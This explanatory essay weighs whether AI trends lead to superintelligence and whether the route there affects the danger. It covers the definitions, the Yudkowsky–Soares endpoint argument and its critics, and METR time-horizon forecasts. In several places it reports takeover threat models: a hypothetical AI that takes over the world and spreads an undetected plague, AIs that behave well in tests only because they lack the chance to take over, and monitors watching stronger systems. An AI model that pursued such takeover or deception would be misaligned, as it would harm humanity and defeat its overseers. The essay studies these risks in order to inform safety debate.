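# Whether Superintelligent AI Is Where Current Trends Lead, and Whether the Steps on the Way Matter for Judging Its Risk

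## What the question asks

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Under stricter definitions, it also exceeds what large organisations, or humanity as a whole, can do. No such system exists, but many of the largest AI organisations aim to build human-level AI within the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after human-level AI.

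Some writers on AI risk hold that the danger lies in superintelligence itself, so the order and speed of the steps before it make little difference. Others argue that those steps determine the outcome, or that they are the only evidence anyone has. The two camps are hard to compare, partly because they use the same words for different things and often answer different questions.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most mental tasks, but writers differ on which humans and which tasks. Genewein and colleagues set the standard at the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it higher, defining AGI as a system at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people. Ten abilities, including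 reasoning, mathematics and several kinds of memory, count for 10% each, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a model with that gap can't score above 90%, so it would fall short of AGI however well it did on the other nine.

Some people think the term is not worth saving. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using a well-educated adult as the yardstick, on the grounds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, also mostly avoid the term. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone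 Dies*, they point out that there was no exact day when computers reached human-level chess, though computers had passed that level by the time one could easily beat the world champion.

A milestone is a capability or event short of superintelligence that people can recognise when it happens, such as AI doing a researcher's job. The defeat of the world chess champion was a milestone in this sense, unlike "human-level chess". Writers disagree about whether AGI is a milestone.

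Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a deliberately cartoonish example of failure, in which an AI has the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds it more effective to take control of the world and put electrodes into people's facial muscles. Its goal is the same as before, but it has more options. If real systems work like that, good conduct in a weak system is poor evidence about how a strong one will behave. How far they do work like that is one of the main points in dispute.

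Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it could take months or decades. Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that how hard it is to keep control of a superintelligence depends significantly on how fast takeoff happens. This is a reason to think the path matters, though a slow takeoff helps only if people use the extra time.

### How high the bar for superintelligence is

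Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, good judgement and social skills. The comparison is with individual brains. Bostrom explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and do worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's later definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), similarly describes a mind whose abilities go far beyond those of humans in "virtually all domains of interest".

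Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two levels of AI. "Superhuman" AI is "clearly overall better than the smartest individual humans" at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still do better at a few tasks. "Superintelligent" AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups of humans can compete with it in any practically important domain.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind also measure against groups, defining ASI as a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with better technology they might first build an ASI and then give it the problem. Genewein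 and colleagues considered and rejected a stricter definition, under which adding a large group of humans to the system would no longer improve its results. They draw no sharp line between AGI and ASI because they treat intelligence as a continuum. They borrow a formal measure of it, an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily.

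These differences matter in practice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In April 2026, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether that is superintelligence, under a post titled *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. Some thought it plainly was, and one quoted Bostrom's book in support. The post's author replied that the accomplishments Amodei expects from those geniuses "are not the things you get out of a superintelligence". Another commenter quoted an interview in which Amodei argued that intelligence has diminishing returns. In biology, he thinks, someone still has to run the experiments and get the medicines past the regulators, so a mind far above genius level might not be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. Someone could agree with Amodei about how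 intelligent AI will become and still disagree about how quickly it will change the world.

The answer depends on how superintelligence is defined. If the bar is low, such as being better than any one person, it is easier to show that trends lead to superintelligence but harder to show that its arrival would be a catastrophe, since organisations full of capable people would still be around to respond. With a high bar, such as humans being unable to compete at all, the danger needs much less further argument because the definition already includes a good part of it, but it takes far more evidence to show that AI is heading there. An argument that uses the low bar for the forecast and the high bar for the danger has not shown that the AI it forecasts would be dangerous.

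The bar for superintelligence also determines how large the gap is between AGI and ASI, and so how much can happen in between. Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for human extinction, and the takeover scenario in their book begins with AIs only slightly smarter than humans. If they are right, the danger starts at an intermediate step between AGI and ASI, as DeepMind defines ASI.

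### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made the founding argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins hopefully: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In the passage Müller quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

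Later writers call the mechanism recursive improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. Good argues only about what would follow if a machine already surpassed everyone, and he doesn't say how long each round of redesign would take.

Bostrom's 1998 paper started from a lower level, human-level AI, and gave several reasons why superintelligence should follow soon after. AIs would help to build better AIs. Faster chips would make the same AI think faster even without better software, and a few doublings would produce what Bostrom called weak superintelligence, a mind with human abilities that runs much faster. Funding would rise sharply because improvements become far more valuable once AI can do what people do. Developers could also copy a skill from one AI to another, whereas each human has to learn it from scratch.

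Bostrom also argued that every step towards superintelligence is profitable, and that "nowhere on the path is there any natural stopping point" where opponents could plausibly call for a halt. He accepted that strong political opposition might form once AI reached human level, but thought development might well continue anyway.

Bostrom's 2015 talk added physical reasons why machines could surpass brains. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire perhaps 200 times. Signals in computers can approach the speed of light, compared with 100 metres a second at most in nerves. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Bostrom said the AI train "doesn't stop at Humanville Station". He pictured AI climbing with great effort from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, then to that of a "village idiot", and moments later passing the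 physicist Ed Witten.

The physics is good evidence that intelligence above the human level is possible. It is much weaker evidence about when or how quickly anyone will get there, as Bostrom's own predictions illustrate. His 1998 paper put the lowest plausible estimate of the brain's processing power at 10^14 operations a second and expected the best supercomputers to reach it between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005. In a postscript written that month, Bostrom noted this and added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. That was consistent with the paper, which had allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had such machines to work with and had treated software as a separate problem. But reaching the milestone on time gave little indication of how close superintelligence was. In 2008 Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence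 by 2033 at less than 50%.

Müller's more basic complaint is that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence is a single quantity, so that all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. If it is several quantities, AI can be far above human level in one and well below it in another. Genewein and colleagues accept that progress may be uneven in this way, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives. They still side with Bostrom on the main point, because they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts what large collectives of AIs can do together. They think diminishing returns or limits on computing power are more likely to determine where it levels off.

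### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has already reached several milestones that recently looked distant. During 2026, AI systems proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. They also produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Genewein and colleagues list these results alongside work in software engineering. AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted the repairs.

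The same authors do not think AGI has arrived. They write that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and that the automation of AI research has only just begun. This differs from the order on Bostrom's ladder, because AI has produced mathematics that would make a researcher's career but does not yet match the median person across the board.

### Four questions

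People who argue about whether the path to superintelligence matters are usually arguing about one of these:

1. Is superintelligence where current trends lead?
2. Does the path change the danger?
3. Can people learn about the danger from milestones?
4. Do milestones help or hinder action?

Whether current trends lead to superintelligence depends partly on whether the methods keep working or reach a ceiling, and partly on what people choose to do. Evidence about one does not settle the other. For example, governments could agree by treaty to stop development while test scores were still rising steadily and the methods still worked.

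Whether the path changes the danger is a question about cause and effect. Suppose superintelligence comes either way. Would a slower takeoff make a bad outcome less likely? Would it help if AI became good at alignment research before it became good at breaking into computers? On the view that only the endpoint matters, neither would help much.

A milestone can be evidence about a later outcome without helping to cause it. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer has no effect on the storm. Similarly, an AI that deceives its testers may reveal something about its successors without making them any worse. A step can also change the outcome without any sign beforehand of whether the change will be for better or worse.

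The question about action concerns people and institutions more than machines. An alarming event might push a government to regulate, and a company can write a rule requiring stronger safeguards once its models reach a certain ability. But people can also end up waiting for a milestone instead of preparing.

People who agree that superintelligence would be dangerous can still answer the two questions differently. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, saying "obviously building a massively superhuman thing would be extremely dangerous", and then, "So don't do that." The participant guessed that Amodei and some other founders of Anthropic plan to build something weaker and use it to help humanity. Someone with this plan accepts the whole case that superintelligence would be dangerous but denies that development has to reach it. For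 them the steps on the way matter a great deal, because the plan depends on where development stops. Yudkowsky and Soares give nearly the opposite answers. They expect AI to surpass humans at some point, and they say that their argument does not depend on whether ChatGPT already counts as a general intelligence.

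## The argument that only the destination matters

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger lies in superintelligence itself. This endpoint argument rests on their view that it is easier to predict where AI development ends than how it gets there, so they can leave open whether ChatGPT is a general intelligence. They make the case at length in their book and its online supplement. *The Problem* (2025) is a shorter version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president.

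### Hard calls and easy calls

In the book's introduction, *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, Yudkowsky and Soares sort predictions by how much they depend on details that nobody can know. The date of an invention is a hard call because it depends on a great many such details. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, notes in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that for this reason Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive, which methods will produce it, or how, step by step, it would defeat humanity.

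An easy call is a prediction about where a system will end up, whichever path it takes. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, you can't calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but you can be nearly certain that the ice will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that "we know where almost all paths lead", in a passage from their book that Lincoln Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* They make the same point about a lottery ticket, which will almost certainly lose even though nobody knows which numbers the buyer will pick or which will come up.

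Their other main example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. To predict its moves you would have to play as well as it does, yet you can easily predict that it will beat you. The supplement page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains how both can be true. The rules of chess determine what follows from every position, but no player can see all the consequences. When a much stronger player makes a move that surprises you, you have probably missed something about the position, so you still expect them to win. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect that as a superintelligence gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but it will be easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

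Predictions that seem easy can still be wrong. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her near the end of their book as a reason for some hope.

The distinction also means that an implausible illustration doesn't refute the argument. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds parts of the book's long story about an AI named Sable taking over the world implausible. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Sable later starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody ever suspects that an AI is responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the sequence of events as a hard call, so these objections leave their main claim untouched. But that also makes it harder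 to say what would count against them before the predicted outcome, which is a common complaint about their work.

### The argument as premises

The argument has four premises, and some of them are about the path:

1. AI can become far more capable than humans. This is not about the path.
2. Developers will keep making AI more capable until it surpasses humanity. This is about the path, because people could stop.
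3. Present methods do not let developers fix an AI's goals, so the superintelligence they produce will have goals that nobody intended. This is partly about the path, because methods can improve.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would get rid of humanity, and humanity could not prevent it. This is mostly about the endpoint, but it also depends on what defences people have by then.

If all four are true, everyone dies.

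MIRI argues that AI progress won't stop at human level, based on physical advantages like those Bostrom listed and on past experience. The human birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the brain, but developers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest.

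MIRI also makes a stronger claim, that once AI can do a task at all, it very soon vastly outperforms every human at it. When *The Problem* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter listed chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding as counterexamples. Another thought that AI typically takes up to ten years to cross the range of human ability, and often just a few. A defender of the piece agreed that the wording was exaggerated. The premise doesn't depend on this claim, because AI could also pass human level slowly. But if roughly human-level AI exists for several years first, people will already have it to work with when superintelligence arrives. One critic thought that three years of such AI would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely.

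Kraus finds three grounds in the book for expecting developers to keep going. Companies say they plan to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, they could use AI to automate AI research, and nothing in physics forbids the result. People once thought aeroplanes and nuclear weapons were unattainable too. Yudkowsky and Soares generalise from such cases that if physics allows something, someone will eventually do it. Yet they hope to make this premise false through an international treaty to stop the research, and MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" that could shut down the most advanced AI projects. They therefore hold that stopping matters but that most other differences between paths to superintelligence don't.

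The premise about goals rests on how developers train AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. That taste helped people pass on their genes until they invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce goals that similarly stand in for what developers want, but diverge from it as the AI grows more capable. MIRI also thinks that a superintelligence will almost certainly pursue goals of some kind, because finishing a long task despite unexpected events requires steering persistently towards a result.

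Kraus doubts the comparison with evolution. No engineer watched over natural selection, paused it to check on it, set tests and changed the process. AI companies can do all of this, and they also have to sell useful products and obey laws. This weakens evolution as evidence that they will fail, though it doesn't show that they will succeed.

The premises also differ in timing. The principle that people eventually do whatever physics allows sets no deadline, but the premise about goals concerns present methods and present understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly limit their easy call to what happens "if superintelligence gets built anytime soon". The two premises support their conclusion only if superintelligence arrives before the methods become good enough. MIRI thinks that solving alignment could take several generations of researchers, and that the world is extremely unlikely to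 have that long. The argument therefore needs at least one fact about the order of events.

The final premise covers both motive and ability. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, without rivals and without being shut down, so MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to want humans out of the way whatever those goals are. It calls this a "default endpoint for a variety of paths". The reasoning again resembles a lottery, in which most of the goals an AI could end up with are losing tickets for humanity. A lottery ticket will probably lose because every number has the same chance of being drawn, but training doesn't draw goals at random. Counting the bad goals therefore shows little without some account of which goals training favours. MIRI attempts such an account with its comparison to evolution, and much of the argument depends on it.

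As for ability, MIRI asks readers to imagine at least a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking at 10,000 times human speed, which would fit nearly two hundred years of thinking into every week. MIRI accepts that experiments take time and that technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times faster, but expects such minds to find ways to need fewer tests. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies and biology labs would block some of Sable's routes, and cheap AI monitors could read what a more capable system writes. By the time a full superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might side with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either. It is uncertain whether such defences would be enough, but which of them exist will depend on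 what people do on the way to superintelligence.

### Whether speed changes the outcome

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome. They think it fairly likely that an AI will improve itself into a superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, and "it doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly". They think speed does matter for deciding when to act. If AI might leap ahead after crossing some threshold, people who wait until it matches humans at everything may have very little time to act.

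AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter post from July 2025, comes close to the same position. The fear is a world with AI that is more capable than humanity and has the wrong goals, and how smoothly the world gets there "seems less important". The post does raise a doubt, though, because a smooth transition might give people more chances to shut the AI down, or it might be so gradual that they never react.

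In *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's whole case depends on an intelligence explosion, which their book hardly defends. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she expects humanity to get more than one chance to align superintelligence. Max Harms, who works on alignment, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately told a story in which the AIs can't improve themselves much until after humanity has lost control. He also argues that none of the book's main claims depends on the speed of takeoff. Those claims are that AI can surpass humans, that its mind would be alien and opaque, that training can't simply make it nice, and that nearly any AI would want power. The remaining dispute is over whether humanity gets only one chance.

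Harms accepts that slow progress helps, because researchers can learn from systems that are not yet very dangerous. But if a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, people still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed. Collier replied in the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that MIRI's case still needs a radical break of some kind, even if it isn't the classic intelligence explosion. AI progress will continue up to superintelligence, so the world that builds it will probably look quite different from today's, which affects the prospects for alignment.

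Harms is right that none of the premises is about speed. But if going slowly helps, as Harms also says, then speed affects the probability that things go wrong. The claim that takeoff speed makes no difference to the outcome therefore holds only if that probability is very high at any realistic speed. For anyone who thinks alignment is hard but manageable, speed matters a good deal.

### The gap between before and after

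The claim that there is only one chance comes from what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, in a line Adler quotes from their book, the AI "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it on the first try.

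*A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the supplement, explains why tests run before an AI could take over might mislead. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. The townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI with no realistic chance of taking over faces different choices from one that has such a chance. Researchers could try to trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance, but then they would only be studying an AI that they can fool.

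In a thought experiment on the same page, aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws, which predict almost everything they have measured. Their only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They would feel ready but fail, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light.

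If an AI capable of taking over ever exists, there has to be a first one, so getting there in small steps doesn't remove the gap. In a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, a defender of the book wrote, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

How much the gap matters depends on how closely the test resembles the first real use. One commenter in the discussion of *The Problem* compared cars with satellites, which both have a first real use. Engineers can trust a crash test because the car on the road is almost exactly like the one they crashed. Satellite engineers can put each part in a vacuum chamber, but the chamber still has gravity, and the radiation differs from that in space. Kraus makes the related point that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect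 a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return.

Their best answer is that the dangerous AI would, for the first time, have a real option to take over. That difference exists at any takeoff speed. But it makes the earlier tests misleading only if the AI was behaving well because it lacked the option, as the AI in Bostrom's smile example did. If its goals were good all along, gaining the option doesn't change how it behaves. Because of this difference, people can't fully check their work in advance, but that doesn't mean the work will probably fail.

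Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Without denying that people can learn beforehand, Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that many things will change at once when AI becomes able to take over, that researchers will foresee only some of them, and that getting two-thirds of their solutions right would not be enough.

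### Whether anyone can predict an end without the steps

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI progress, challenged the idea of easy calls in an online discussion of MIRI's communications strategy. By his reading, several people at MIRI put the probability of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless there is a global pause, while he put it below 20%. He argued that a theory good enough to justify such confidence should also yield new predictions about the years before the catastrophe. According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answered that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett wrote that this "seems like a cop-out", because forecasting usually gets harder further into the future.

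MIRI's defenders offered counterexamples, beginning with the climate. Scientists can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100, although nobody can predict the weather two months ahead. Barnett replied that weather is a single outcome and climate is an average, so the example doesn't compare an early date with a late one. To match Yudkowsky's claim, the climate of 2040 would have to be harder to predict than the climate of 2100. Others pointed out that forecasts for 2100 come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070 and depend on assumptions about carbon emissions in every year up to 2100.

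Another participant gave the example of an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth. The astronomer can generally say where the asteroid will be on the way, but may not know its colour, which plays no part in the prediction. The participant concluded that nobody should expect MIRI to predict everything about the years before superintelligence, but that a correct theory should predict something about them. MIRI does predict in *The Problem* that AI should appear more goal-directed as it gets better at long tasks.

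In some cases, though, the end is easier to predict than the middle. One defender gave rough figures for the Gulf Stream, assuming that it will collapse by 2095, with 2050 as the middle estimate. On those figures, it has about a 60% chance of still flowing in 2040, but less than a 5% chance in 2100. The outcome in 2100 is easier to predict because the collapse will have had time to happen. The same person gave a radioactive atom as a simpler example.

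Suppose that the atom's half-life is one minute. In every minute that it survives, it has a 50% chance of decaying. The probability that it lasts *t* minutes is therefore

2^(−*t*).

Nobody can predict when it will decay. It has a one-in-twenty chance of decaying within the first 4.4 seconds and a one-in-twenty chance of lasting more than 4 minutes and 19 seconds. But the probability that it survives an hour is 2^(−60), less than one in a billion billion. This is an extreme exception to Barnett's general rule.

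It works because physicists know the law of decay and because the atom has only one place to end up. They have measured the half-life on enormous numbers of identical atoms, and they know that it doesn't change with time. Suppose instead that the chance of decay fell by half each minute, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. The probability that the atom never decays would then be

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29.

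An outcome that was almost certain now fails to happen more than a quarter of the time. Similarly, a constant yearly chance of an AI catastrophe adds up to near certainty if it continues for long enough, but a chance that shrinks quickly as people learn may not. Whether the chance stays constant or shrinks depends on the path AI development takes.

The atom also has to have a single final state. Potassium-40 decays to calcium about 89% of the time and to argon about 11% of the time. Someone who knew only that every potassium-40 atom eventually decays could not say which element a given atom would become. They could not even give the odds without the percentages, which physicists had to measure.

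Barnett made essentially this objection. He agreed that in some systems the end is easier to predict than the middle, and that chemists, for example, have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a reaction to settle into a stable state. But he had seen no comparable argument that the world would settle into one predictable state after AGI, almost regardless of how people developed it. Even if it did, he added, MIRI would need more evidence to show that all humans would be dead in that state.

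He also thought the chess comparison left out too much. It assumes that humans and AI are playing a game only one side can win, that all the humans form one player and all the AIs another, and that the AI wants to win at all. It also leaves winning undefined. An AI could end up with more resources than humanity without killing anyone. The rules of chess settle all of this, and people have watched Stockfish beat strong players many times. Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle it for superintelligence with their premises about goals and power, so the comparison helps only someone who already accepts those premises. It shows that people can predict the result without knowing the AI's moves if the AI is trying to defeat humanity and is much better at it than they are.

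Another defender compared superintelligence to flight. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would one day fly, long before anyone had a working machine, because birds can fly. His reasoning didn't depend on the details of the design, and later designers abandoned some of what early ones had copied from birds' wings. Similarly, human intelligence proves that intelligence is physically possible, and it would be odd if humans happened to be at the maximum. This is a good argument that people can build something smarter than themselves. But we can learn little from human minds about what a superintelligence would want, just as Leonardo could not have learned from birds whether air travel would be safe.

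### The modest conclusion and the strong one

Barnett accepted that someone will one day develop superintelligence and that people should be cautious when they do. He rejected the claim that extinction is likely unless the world pauses. That claim needs much more support than the case for caution does.

The modest conclusion follows if AI can far surpass humans, such an AI could defeat humanity, and nobody can yet be confident about its goals. It doesn't require a forecast of what the AI will want. Quirk accepts these premises and doubts that a superintelligence would certainly turn on people, but still concludes that nobody should build one, whether the probability of disaster is 10%, 50% or 90%. Adler thinks even a 1 or 2% risk would be outlandish to tolerate if anything could reduce it.

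The strong conclusion requires every premise to be very probable. If each of the four has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90%, and to reach that figure the premises would need to average more than 97% each. Even if we assume that developers do build superintelligence soon, which grants the first two premises, the other two would need to average about 95%. The calculation covers only one route to extinction, and others would add to the total, but the strong conclusion still leaves little room for doubt about goals and defences. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review* (2025), agrees with most of the book but would change its title claim to say that everyone "probably" dies.

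The difference between the two conclusions has practical importance because caution has downsides too. Quirk reaches much the same recommendation as Yudkowsky and Soares while believing less, but Barnett expects AI to be very good for people alive today, so he is much more hesitant than MIRI to shut the field down. Another reader of *The Problem* strongly supported building an off switch but thought a long halt would itself be expensive and risky. For people like them, it matters whether the danger is 10% or 90%, and whether a few more years of alignment research, better security or a slower takeoff would reduce it.

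## Whether capability measurements point to superintelligence

The endpoint argument assumes that AI can become far more capable than people and that developers will keep improving it until it does. The most direct evidence comes from testing successive generations of models, and in late 2026 the results are improving very fast. It is harder to tell how far models still have to go, because no test has a score that marks superintelligence.

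### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurement is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

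Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a certain kind of file from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up, by a factor of 30, a program that tests trading strategies.

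METR then timed skilled professionals, who averaged about five years of experience, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times. Each model attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

Models fail more often at tasks that take people longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve in which the probability of success *p* falls as the task length *t* grows:

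*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half whatever β is, so *h* is the time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. Such a model succeeds at about 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon and about 35% of tasks twice as long.

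The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's chance of success also isn't 50% on every task at its horizon. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. The people used for comparison are more like new hires than experienced employees. When Kwa and colleagues used some of METR's own coding jobs as a check, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

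In the original results, the horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) calls this about a working week, which slightly overstates it.

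Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's previous update in January, had already calculated about the same rate. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. As of November, growth had not slowed.

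### From 27 hours to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, until September 2028. The horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about nine and a half months, in September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their slower trend to a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

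The answer depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The table shows how such changes affect the extrapolation.

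| Assumption | Months until a 2,000-hour horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 |
| Doubling time 10% longer | 25 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | 27 |
| 80% success instead of 50%, with a horizon five times shorter | 31 |
| Return to doubling every seven months | 43 |

Even a large error in the estimate of the current horizon would shift the arrival of a year-long horizon by only a few months. A return to the old pace of growth would nearly double the wait, but a year-long horizon would still arrive in 2030.

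A machine that could complete half of the year-long tasks a competent professional could, to a similar standard, would be extraordinary. But it would not be a superintelligence, because it would still be well short of beating the best humans. Also, most of METR's tasks are software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and much valuable work can't be checked this way.

The other half of the attempts would fail. METR (2026) pointed out in a January reply to common misreadings that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On the curve above, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours and a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure is only an illustration of how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, since METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly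 varied tasks at each length.

METR's time-horizon scale can't be extended to superintelligence as DeepMind defines it, a system that beats tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. METR counts only work that nobody can split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Ten thousand experts would put in 200 million hours, which is about 23 doublings from 27 hours, or not quite seven years. That calculation is meaningless because it treats the work of ten thousand people in parallel as one very long task.

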